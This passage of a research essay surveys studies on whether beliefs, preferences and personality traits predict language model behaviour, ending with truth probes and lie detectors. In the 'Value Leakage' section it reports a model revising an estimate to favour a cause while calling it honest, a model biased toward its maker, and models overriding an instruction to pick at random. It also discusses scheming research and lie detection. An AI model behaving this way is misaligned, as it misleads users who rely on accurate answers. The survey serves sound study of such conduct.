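The test was to estimate *z* from the three probability answers and use it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then to do the reverse. The scores quoted earlier for the most capable models, 0.8 to 0.95 for ranking and an R² of 0.6 to 0.9, come from this test, so *z* was far more useful for prediction than the model's overall rate of saying yes. The weaker models scored much lower. Their chance of saying yes also rose with *z*, but weakly and noisily, while the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a fixed threshold.

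The forecasts also remained accurate for an unseen framing (thresholds, costs or bets) and for an unseen domain. For these tests, Smolin and Wilder used the equation with the threshold. Finally, they changed framing and domain at once, for instance predicting bets about werewolves from screening decisions and forecasts of experiments. For the strongest models, the forecasts still had AUCs close to 1 and an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, but for weaker models they were much less accurate than on familiar questions.

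A single question, which asked the model to state a probability, accounted for most of this predictive performance. To measure its share, Smolin and Wilder subtracted 0.5, the score expected from guessing, from each ranking score and compared the results. For example, if all the other answers gave a score of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive performance. For the best models, the share was above 90%.

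Weaker models used probabilities less consistently, and many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. In every framing, GPT-5.6 Terra switched near the threshold in the prompt. Qwen3 32B was less accurate, and Gemma 3 4B was the least accurate. Smolin and Wilder point out that a reluctance to bet could be aversion to risk. They still think it is useful to attribute degrees of belief to the weaker models, because answers in every framing rise with *z*, but they would not assume that the models hold these beliefs as probabilities.

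### Is it a belief or a common factor?

When people who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, psychologists can summarise each person's scores with a single number called a common factor. It can be used to predict a person's score on one test from their scores on the others, but it isn't a belief. The answers about kidney disease would have a common factor even if yes answers were just more likely for older patients. High scores on familiar questions therefore don't show that *z* is a degree of belief.

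Transfer to an unseen framing is harder to explain by a common factor. Suppose a forecaster has seen a model's answers about thresholds and costs but none about bets. A common factor ranks the patients, so it predicts which ones the model will be readier to bet on. It doesn't predict the point at which the model will stop accepting bets, because it doesn't connect a win of 4 points with a threshold of 20%. If *z* is a probability, that connection follows from the arithmetic of the bet. The forecasts for the strongest models got the level of the answers roughly right as well as the order, as their R² shows. Measuring *z* in one way also makes it possible to predict the results of measuring it in another, which is what Miller wanted from thirst as a variable.

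Two looser versions of the analysis had nearly the same predictive performance as the original in all 27 combinations of model and domain. One estimated two numbers for each case instead of one, and the other replaced the logit equation with a spline, a flexible curve that only had to keep rising. The similar performance counts against a second influence that varies from case to case, such as how alarming a patient's profile sounds. It doesn't rule out a steady dislike of betting, because α would absorb that.

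Both versions still predict every answer through one or two hidden numbers. An unrestricted input-output test would use a classifier that receives the case, the wording of the question and the model's other answers, and learns from the same data to predict the next answer directly. Smolin and Wilder don't report one. In the medical cases, a regression on age, diabetes and the threshold might predict many decisions without using any of the model's answers about that patient. That regression would be useless for Werewolf because it relies on medical details.

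A simpler rule, which predicts a yes whenever the model's stated probability is above the threshold implied by the prompt, would probably also work after the change of domain. This rule connects outputs with other outputs and mentions no belief. Since the stated probability alone recovers over 90% of the predictive performance in the best models, the rule should do nearly as well as *z* for them. The prompts also ask for reasoning before the answer, so a capable model can write out an estimate and compare it with the threshold. One could call that number a risk estimate and make the same forecasts. The transfer results are thus evidence for a number that behaves like a probability whatever the stakes. Decision theorists mean little more than this by "degree of belief", but anyone who means more by "belief" needs other evidence.

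The results cover only questions about a single yes-or-no fact, and no user argues with the answers. Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case in which a program couldn't read all sixteen of a model's answers. This left only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B and 81% for Gemma 3 4B, so those two models may look more orderly than they are. The exclusions hardly affect the strongest models, which lost almost no cases.

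### When stated probabilities and actions disagree

Other researchers have found that models act against the probabilities they state. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, a study Wilder also worked on, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked four models, including two settings of GPT-5, for the probability that a patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, the models could diagnose the condition, rule it out or decline to decide.

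If the stated probability contains all the model's information about whether a patient is ill, its decision should add nothing. For example, among patients to whom the model gives a 30% chance of heart disease, those it diagnoses should be ill no more often than those it clears. Yamin and colleagues found that the decisions did add information for every combination of model and disease. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting who was ill by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but by only 5 or 6% for the other models.

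The researchers assumed that a model's preferences depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but they didn't need to know what those preferences were. Without this restriction, one could explain any diagnosis by saying that the model likes to diagnose patients with that particular profile. They also checked whether the models' choices shifted towards diagnosis as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly met this condition in nine of the 16 combinations and clearly violated it in only one, Llama with feverish children.

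Random variation in the probabilities the models state could produce the extra information. Suppose a model's degree of belief is 25% for one patient and 35% for another, but it states 30% for both. It is more likely to diagnose the second patient, who is also more likely to be ill, so its decision adds information to the stated probability even though the model has a single degree of belief about each patient. Smolin and Wilder looked for leftover information after estimating *z* from all sixteen answers, and found very little for capable models. But their estimate included the decision under test, which makes the check easier to pass.

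Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) report larger mismatches in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They took 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, asked seven models how likely each event was, and then offered them bets at the market's odds. A model that gives an event a 30% chance should bet against it when the market price implies 45%. Each model at most 79% of the time bet on the side its own probability favoured, and the GPT models usually bet on the other side. All but one of the models chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin, so trouble with the arithmetic doesn't explain the mismatches.

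Unlike the first question, the betting prompt showed the market price and told the model to form its own estimate before betting, so the model may have bet on a new estimate. Raising an estimate from 30% towards a price of 45% still wouldn't justify a bet on yes, but the sample prompt that Pal and colleagues print includes an example bet on yes and none on no, which may have led some models to bet on yes. Each model bet in much the same way when the researchers changed how it was told to value money, so the models seem to have had a stable way of betting that their earlier probabilities failed to predict.

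Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A model with a settled degree of confidence should mostly change answers it is unsure of. GPT-4o did, with a rank correlation of 0.84 between confidence and keeping its answer, while the correlation for the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.44. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation depended on how the researchers measured confidence. It was 0.59 when they counted how often the model repeated its answer in 100 attempts, and 0.04 when they used the probability it assigned to the answer being true. The researchers accept that their measures may be poor, or that the models may have no fixed confidence to measure.

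A forecaster who assumes that models act rationally on their stated confidence can also err consistently in one direction. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) penalised wrong answers and let models abstain. The models' stated confidence was informative enough to show when abstaining was the better choice, but they mostly answered anyway, even when the penalties were high. A forecast based on their record of nearly always answering would have been more accurate.

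The probabilities that models state also break the rules of probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a 10% chance of having a disease, and expects a test to be positive for 90% of ill people and 30% of healthy ones. By Bayes' rule, a positive test should raise the 10% to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. If the model instead answers 40% when it sees the positive test, it contradicts its own numbers. The 40% may still be correct, as it would be if only 15% of healthy people test positive. *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian* (Chen, Jörke and colleagues, 2026) concludes from results like this that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate. Depending on how the models were given evidence, their probabilities changed in a nearly Bayesian way or in a way that looked like a learned shortcut, and the shortcuts often did better on the task.

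Yamin and colleagues tested another rule. If a model estimates that 40% of certain patients have jaundice, and that the chance of disease is 50% with jaundice and 10% without, its estimate for a patient not yet checked for jaundice should be 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. The gap between the models' direct estimates and the calculated ones was usually larger than for a statistical baseline. Models whose decisions matched their stated probabilities well didn't necessarily do well on this test.

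These findings mostly don't conflict with those of Smolin and Wilder. A model can break the rules of probability and still be predictable. If it accepts bets only when its stated probability is at least ten points above the break-even level, it turns down many good bets, but anyone who knows this habit can predict its choices. A test of rationality counts such habits as failures, whereas Smolin and Wilder fit them in their main analysis. They also studied how belief relates to action at one moment, while Bayes' rule concerns how beliefs change with evidence. And a model may act on its own preference instead of the one in the prompt, as *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports from earlier work. Its action can then be inconsistent with its stated probability even though that probability reflects its belief.

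The wrong-sided bets are harder to reconcile, because caution would make a model bet less without making it switch sides. Pal and colleagues tested models older than GPT-5.6 Terra, and framing effects had largely disappeared in the strongest models that Smolin and Wilder studied, so newer models might well bet on the right side. To find out, someone would have to show current models the market price both when asking for a probability and when offering the bet.

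### Does the belief belong to the model or the conversation?

All conversations with a model use the same weights, but each has its own text. A belief could belong to the model, in which case it should appear in every conversation, or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder also mention the possibility that it belongs to the persona the model adopts.

They tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, a model wrote five pieces of reasoning about the unknown fact and answered the probability question five times after each piece. About half the variation among answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. For example, five pieces of reasoning about one patient might lead to average probabilities spread between 10% and 30%, with the answers after each piece varying about as much around their own average.

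Smolin and Wilder then predicted some answers from other answers about the same case. These forecasts beat guessing even when the answers followed different pieces of reasoning, so the conversations had something in common. The forecasts were usually better, sometimes substantially, when the answers followed the same reasoning. This improvement could reflect a belief that forms during the conversation, or simply the fact that the reasoning is part of the prompt for the next answer, and text that ends by calling the disease unlikely makes a low number more probable.

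*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) found that the probabilities models give in separate conversations often break the rules of probability, for instance by failing to add up to 1 or by changing when the prompt describes the same event differently. The stronger models were mostly coherent within one dialogue, but they could see their earlier answers and may have made the later ones fit. Even within one conversation, a model may not have a settled belief from the start, since *From Drift to Coherence* reports that a model's probabilities drift at first when it answers the same multiple-choice question repeatedly.

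Before a conversation begins, a forecaster can use answers from other conversations to estimate roughly what a model will say about a patient on average. Once the model has written its reasoning, answers that follow the same text predict its decision better, and the text itself very likely does too.

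## Preferences and personality inferred from answers

Smolin and Wilder's prompts specified how bad a missed diagnosis or a lost bet would be, so a forecaster only had to estimate the model's degree of belief. In ordinary use nobody specifies this, so a forecaster also needs to know what the model prefers. Language models' choices between outcomes form orderly rankings, but it is much less clear that these rankings predict anything except further choices.

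### From choices to a ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, drawing each pair from a list of 500. The list included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model could answer only A or B. Because models sometimes pick whichever option comes first, the researchers asked every question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

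They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce these frequencies. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies a little from one question to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The chance that it picks *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If the two means are equal, the chance is 50%.

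Suppose every variance is 0.5, which makes the square root 1, and a model picks a new library over a new park 76% of the time and the park over a parrot 69% of the time. Φ(0.7) is 0.76 and Φ(0.5) is 0.69, so the library's mean is 0.7 above the park's, and the park's is 0.5 above the parrot's. That puts the library 1.2 above the parrot, and the model should pick it over the parrot 88% of the time, since Φ(1.2) is 0.88. If the model instead picked the parrot over the library half the time, no single scale with these variances would fit its choices.

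For 500 outcomes, the method fits 1,000 numbers, two per outcome, and uses them to forecast the model's choice in each of the 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues found that these forecasts were more accurate for larger models. Larger models' preferences were also more consistent. If a model chose at random, its preferences would form a cycle, such as *x* over *y*, *y* over *z* and *z* over *x*, in a quarter of all triples. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle.

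The utilities also imply trade-offs. The researchers fitted the curve *a* × ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives in a given country. If *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for one of them, one life there has the same utility as ten in the other, because ln 10 is about 2.3. By this kind of calculation, GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny such a preference when asked outright.

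A model can rank options consistently without having goals, although these results alarmed people who took the rankings for goals. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between two numbers, two baby names or two invented cities, and worded the question in 50 ways. Models picked the larger number 70 to 79% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever name came first 82% of the time. Small changes in wording strengthened some of these tendencies and removed others, often for no apparent reason.

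Models may also copy choices they have read about. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and added that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would rather have 12 coins than 11, so this is no evidence that people prefer Tenits as a currency. Both models still tended to favour Tenits in their own choices. These are old models, but every language model learns from text that is full of reports of what people chose, and copying those choices could produce a consistent ranking without any goal behind it.

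### Preferred outcomes as prizes

Adams and Dickinson changed how much rats valued pellets and so found out whether the rats were pressing a lever to get them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a comparable test on seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. If a model wants the outcomes it picks, it should do better work when good work would bring about those outcomes.

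The researchers first fitted a ranking for each model in four domains: political policies, and saving the lives of people of various religions, people of various countries, and animals of various species. They held back 5% of the pairs of options, and the rankings predicted the models' choices on those pairs with an average accuracy of 94.4%. Some of the pairs must have been easy, since *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, describes the rankings as similar across models and mostly sensible, with more lives ranked above fewer and elephants above cockroaches. A forecaster who always chose the larger number of lives would also have been right often. Accuracy was lowest for policies, where that rule doesn't apply, but was still 92.1%.

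Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote two entries on the same task, one with a promised outcome from the top third of its own ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing what the sponsor had promised. The judges saw each pair in both orders and decided by majority.

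The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs ties. In the rest, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% interval 48.7% to 53.6%). None of the 28 model-task combinations showed a reliable advantage.

A result like this means little if the models couldn't have written better or the judges couldn't have noticed an improvement. Zhou and Ackerman therefore repeated the procedure with other changes to the prompt.

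| Prompt expected to affect quality | Compared with | Its win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Preferred outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4 |
| Plea for the best possible work | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful cause | No cause mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

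The plea for effort had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations, which shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could tell. The prompt without the plea also promised to fund care at a children's hospital. Promising the preferred outcomes produced no better work than that prompt, even though a few words of encouragement would have. The results for harmful causes show that a sentence about what the sponsor will fund can affect the writing.

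Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the prizes were too small. Bigger differences in utility did not reliably produce bigger differences in quality, and the models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference either. Simple measurements of the texts were consistent with the judges' assessments. The plea for effort lengthened the incident reports by 66 words on average, while offering a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than two.

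The result rules out a large effect on these tasks, but the interval leaves room for an advantage of three or four percentage points, and the researchers didn't test the most capable models because of the cost. The test could also miss preferences that exist. A model might write equally well whichever outcome it prefers, as a conscientious translator does equally good work for clients she likes and clients she tolerates. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. And in three of the four domains even the less preferred outcome saved a life, so a model that cared about lives had a reason to try hard for either one. If any of these explanations is right, the models could still have preferences, but the ranking wouldn't help to predict how well they write.

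Mentalistic description partly succeeds with the harmful causes. Someone who thought the models were unwilling to help bad causes would have correctly predicted worse work. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to resist, so a forecaster who knew about the training could have predicted the same thing without mentioning willingness.

### Advice, estimates and games

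Preferences predict other kinds of behaviour much better. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ranked 72 possible donation recipients by asking five unnamed models which of two recipients they preferred. In separate conversations, a user asked which of two recipients to donate to. This advice produced almost the same ranking as the preferences, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide, the correlations were between 0.80 and 0.91.

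This is a modest change of conditions, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are similar questions with the same two answers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have made the models more likely to use their own rankings. A forecaster could do just as well without the word "prefers" by assuming that a model which picks *x* over *y* in one wording will do so in another.

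The refusals are harder to predict from wording alone. Models often declined to give advice, and the researchers counted how many attempts it took to get an answer. All five models refused more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. The models may be averse to those recipients, or they may both rank controversial organisations low and avoid discussing them. Separating these explanations would require recipients that a model ranks low but that are not controversial.

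Slama and colleagues then had the models answer yes-or-no questions about short passages, with each right answer helping the user win money for one of the recipients. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one tended to be less accurate for them, and two showed no relationship. In the model with the strongest relationship, accuracy ranged only from 88.9% to 89.5%. On longer tasks that required tools, such as web research and hacking puzzles, preferences had no detectable effect, though the researchers used only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may override their preferences, or that the preferences are associations learned from text rather than goals.

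Other experiments show that the consequences of an answer can influence what a model says. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number, and to a bad cause otherwise. Other prompts reversed the rule. Most models gave estimates that favoured the good cause, even though the user had asked for the most accurate figure. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots, then revised the figure several times until it reached 36 million, just below the threshold of 40 million. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the estimate as honest.

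Claude models also gave a lower probability that the "AI bubble" would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google.

One weakness of these experiments as evidence for prediction is that Betley and colleagues inferred many of the models' values from the same behaviour that the values were meant to explain. If Claude had favoured OpenAI, they could have attributed the opposite value to it. They avoided this problem in an experiment on leisure activities. They first asked models how much they liked each activity and then, in a separate conversation, asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user. The GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated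 higher. Someone who assumed that the models would follow the instruction would have predicted an even split.

A model's stated preferences can also differ from those its decisions imply. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used models' medical decisions to infer how many times worse they treated a missed illness than a false diagnosis. By the same arithmetic as in Smolin and Wilder's bets, a model that claims a ratio of nine, and must either diagnose or not, should diagnose any patient whose probability of illness is at least 10%. If it starts at 20%, anyone who relied on its claim would wrongly expect it to diagnose patients between 10% and 20%. The inferred ratios described the models' later actions much better than the stated ones did, partly because they came from decisions of the same kind.

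Games offer a more demanding test. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games, one about a public good, one about a shared risk and one about a shared resource. In the public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone, so a selfish player contributes nothing and hopes the others contribute. The researchers also gave the models 15 standard tests from behavioural economics, which measure how much someone cares about their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. They prompted the models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, so there was plenty of variation to predict.

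Preferences estimated from the standard tests didn't consistently predict how the models played, but descriptions fitted to a model's play in one game had some predictive value in the others. Besides preferences, these descriptions allow a player to look only one move ahead, repeat its last action, or occasionally choose for no reason. The predictive success Abels and colleagues found across games therefore supports describing the models as imperfect decision-makers with preferences, though some of it may be due to these habits. The standard tests may have been a poor guide because they usually isolate one concern at a time, whereas in the games a model must weigh its own payoff against the group's.

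| Preferences measured by | Behaviour to predict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between outcomes | Choices between other pairs | 94.4% correct |
| Choices between outcomes | Naming one option freely, such as a painting to save from a fire | Largest models named their top-ranked option over 60% of the time |
| Choices between recipients | Advice on donations | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Choices between recipients | Refusals to advise | Correlation of 0.57 to 0.83 |
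| Choices between recipients | Accuracy in answering questions | Tiny effects in both directions |
| Choices between outcomes | Quality of writing | No reliable effect |
| Ratings of activities | Supposedly random picks | Related in most models |
| Standard economic tests | Play in three games | Inconsistent |
| Play in one game | Play in the others | Some predictive value |

Preferences predict well when the model's answer directly selects one of the things it has ranked, but poorly when the outcome depends on how well the model does something else. The giraffe bet fits this pattern, because a model can win the donation by choosing a different number, which takes no extra skill. But these experiments used different models, prompts and outcomes, so the pattern is still a guess. One could test it by offering the same models the same prizes for giving an estimate on the right side of a threshold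 and for writing a better essay.

### Personality questionnaires

A preference concerns particular outcomes, while a personality trait is supposed to show in many kinds of behaviour. Psychologists usually measure five broad traits, known as the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. People rate how well statements such as "I am always prepared" describe them, and psychologists add up the ratings for each trait. Researchers can give the same questionnaires to language models in minutes, so it would be convenient if the scores predicted the models' behaviour.

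*The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that training models to be assistants made their scores on personality questionnaires more stable and made the traits correlate with one another much as they do in people. But the scores did not reliably predict how the models behaved in tasks that measured things like risk-taking and sycophancy. Telling a model to adopt a certain personality changed its questionnaire answers in the expected direction but had little consistent effect on its behaviour in the tasks.

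Greg Serapio-García and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). They also told models to adopt personalities, some very extraverted and others very shy, then had them answer a questionnaire and write social media posts. Software that estimates personality from text gave the posts scores that agreed well with the questionnaire results, at least for larger, fine-tuned models.

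The results probably differ because the studies tested different kinds of behaviour. A post about one's weekend is a kind of self-description, like the questionnaire. A model told that it is extremely outgoing can tick "I am the life of the party" and write about a party just by following that instruction. In a card game about risk, the model has to work out what an outgoing person would do, with little help from the instruction. So the favourable study shows that a model can describe the same character in two formats, which is useful to someone who wants it to play that character. It doesn't show that a questionnaire can predict what an ordinary assistant will do.

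The unfavourable study may also have been too strict a test of the questionnaires. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that broad traits predict specific behaviour only weakly even in people. Testing self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations and poorly matched contexts could also have hidden a real connection between them. The paper compares the Big Five with the theory of planned behaviour from social psychology, which uses the intention to do one particular thing and predicts what people do considerably better.

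For sycophancy, this would mean replacing "I try to please everyone" with a question about whether the model would change a correct answer if a user disputed it. The narrower question seems more likely to predict behaviour accurately, but it lacks the appeal of an agreeableness score, which, if it worked, would predict behaviour in situations nobody had thought to ask about. A stated intention to keep a correct answer covers only that case, which a tester could usually check directly by disputing a few correct answers.

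Other indirect measures have the same problem. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) mentions earlier findings that GPT-4o strongly associates men with male-dominated jobs in a word task but doesn't systematically favour men when it selects candidates for those jobs. Anyone who had used the word associations to predict discrimination in selection would have been wrong.

### What people expect of models

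People who describe a model in mental terms draw on what they know about other people, which can mislead them. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) by showing people how a question had been answered and asking whether they now expected a right answer to a different question. They collected about 19,000 of these judgements across 79 tasks.

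The judgements were systematic enough for a program to predict them. For instance, someone who sees a correct answer to a hard physics question will expect correct arithmetic too, which is sensible when a person gave the answer. Language models' abilities don't always go together in this way, as McCoy and colleagues found with GPT-4 and ciphers. When mistakes were serious, more capable models could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because an impressive answer made people trust a model with questions it would get wrong.

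Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found a similar error in *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024). People lost too much confidence in an AI that failed at something humans find easy, though such a failure may be a poor guide to its performance on other tasks. In a field experiment with a chatbot for parents, users trusted it less after unhelpful answers that a human would be unlikely to give than after equally unhelpful but more humanlike ones.

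Models have improved a lot since 2024, so the specific mistakes have probably changed. The experiments also concern what people expect a model to be able to do, not what it believes or wants. But they show that the experience behind mental vocabulary, which might have been its main advantage, can make forecasts worse. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues made better forecasts with a classifier trained on each model's own results to predict which demands the model could meet.

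### The case against mental vocabulary

Some researchers conclude that mentalistic vocabulary itself does harm. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compare research on whether AI systems "scheme", meaning secretly pursue their own goals, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They think the ape researchers attributed human traits too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. They think research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

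In a famous anecdote from that period, the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed for the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that his chimpanzee Nim could make sentences. He changed his interpretation after studying films of their sessions, which showed the input as well as the output, because he found that Nim was often repeating what his teacher had just signed.

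Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng (2026) raise a different concern in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*. They document how common human terms have become in papers about language models, and argue that the assumptions behind these terms narrow what researchers try. For example, researchers assume that a model should reason in ordinary language, or that tests written for humans are the right way to measure it. Ibrahim and Cheng grant that such assumptions are often useful, but argue that researchers no longer notice them and so overlook alternatives.

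The findings on preferences are a good example for these critics. Researchers called the rankings "values", and readers naturally assumed that models would act on them. But in Zhou and Ackerman's tests, models did not write better for the outcomes they had picked. Someone who had described the rankings only as "choices between A and B" would have had no reason to expect better writing.

One reply is that a failed attribution refutes only that attribution. A detective who wrongly suspects the butler of wanting the inheritance hasn't shown that motives are useless for solving crimes. Descriptions without mental terms fail too. The rate of agreement couldn't predict what models would do when a textbook made the false claim, but this didn't discredit counting how often models agree. The idea that models might want certain outcomes also prompted researchers to offer those outcomes as prizes, and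 Summerfield himself co-wrote the study in which preferences predicted donation advice and refusals.

This reply is correct but limited, because defenders could give it after every failed prediction. Mentalistic descriptions therefore have to be judged by their overall record of predictions, which would require a fair comparison across many attributions. Each experiment on preferences tests only one or two, and few include a strong competing account that uses no mental terms.

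Until someone makes that comparison, a forecaster who says that a model "prefers" an outcome should specify whether the model will choose it, recommend it to a user or work harder to bring it about. In people these behaviours usually go together, so one word is enough for all three.

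## Internal representations as predictors

Forced choices and questionnaires rely on a model's answers, which often do not match its behaviour in other tasks. Some researchers have therefore looked for a model's beliefs in its activations. If the beliefs are there, a forecaster could find out what a model takes to be true even when it answers falsely.

### Probes for truth

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell claimed that they could tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler describe the method in *Truth is Universal* (2024):

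1. Collect sentences on several topics and label them true or false, such as "The city of Bhopal is in India" (true) and "The giant anteater is a fish" (false).
2. Give the model one sentence at a time and record its activations at one layer.
3. Train a probe on the activations and the labels, without giving it the sentences themselves.
4. Test the probe on activations from new sentences.

Azaria and Mitchell's probe was highly accurate, which suggested that the model represents whether a sentence is true. But they had trained the probe only on affirmative sentences, and it failed when Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested it on negated ones, such as "The giant anteater is not a fish". They concluded that the probe had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sentences but not in general. For example, it might have learned which words usually occur together, such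 as "Bhopal" and "India", regardless of whether the sentence contains "not".

Bürger and colleagues explained the failure by finding two directions in the activations. They approximate the activations for a sentence as

activations ≈ topic average + τ × *t*_G + τ × *p* × *t*_P

where τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. The general direction *t*_G points from false to true in both kinds of sentence. The other direction, *t*_P, points from false to true in affirmative sentences and from true to false in negated ones. The table gives a simplified case in which the two directions are perpendicular and equally long.

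| Sentence | Position along *t*_G | Position along *t*_P | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| False, negated | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In affirmative sentences the two positions always agree, so a probe trained on those alone will learn something like their sum. The sum is 0 for every negated sentence, so it doesn't separate the true ones from the false ones. A probe trained on both kinds of sentence can learn to use *t*_G alone.

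In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the direction *t*_G separated true from false sentences with an AUC of 0.98. It also worked on topics left out of training, on sentences joined by "and" or "or", and on German sentences. A classifier built on these directions and trained only on simple factual sentences was 94% accurate at detecting lies that models told in more realistic scenarios.

These scores measure how well a probe predicts whether a sentence about, for example, anteaters or Bhopal is true. They don't yet show that the probe predicts the model's behaviour.

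### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four conditions that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, summarise them:

- **Accuracy:** the representation is mostly correct on matters where one would expect the model to be right.
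- **Coherence:** it fits with the model's other representations. A model that represents a sentence as true should represent its negation as false.
- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way across subjects.
- **Use:** the model uses it to produce its output.

The probe that failed on negated sentences violated coherence, and arguably accuracy too. The direction *t*_G does much better on both, and it also works on new topics and in German, which is evidence of uniformity.

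For forecasting, it matters most whether the model uses a representation to produce its output, because a representation it doesn't use may stop tracking the output when conditions change. Marks and Tegmark found evidence of use when they altered activations along a truth direction and got models to treat true statements as false and false ones as true. Goldstein and Levinstein still consider the recent evidence on use unclear.

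Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs are coherent without examining its activations. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) attributes a belief to a model only if its answers to related questions agree, and larger models passed these checks more often. Anyone who wants to show that activations are needed has to show that they predict behaviour better than such a test does.

### Detecting lies in 2026

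Probes have done poorly in newer tests on models that output falsehoods for various reasons. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), including Bürger, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tried eight existing probes on 8,916 of the answers. Many of the probes failed, especially when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers by the same character. The researchers call current probes "far from reliable".

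A model that plays a conspiracy theorist may represent the moon landing as fake within the story and as real outside it. "What the model believes" could refer to either representation, so it isn't obvious which one a probe should measure.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, found a similar problem with models that developers train to state falsehoods. They point out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green might still represent it as blue, but it might also have come to represent it as green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. It is lying only in the first case. They surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs that their statements were supposed to contradict. Some earlier probes may therefore have failed because the models were not lying.

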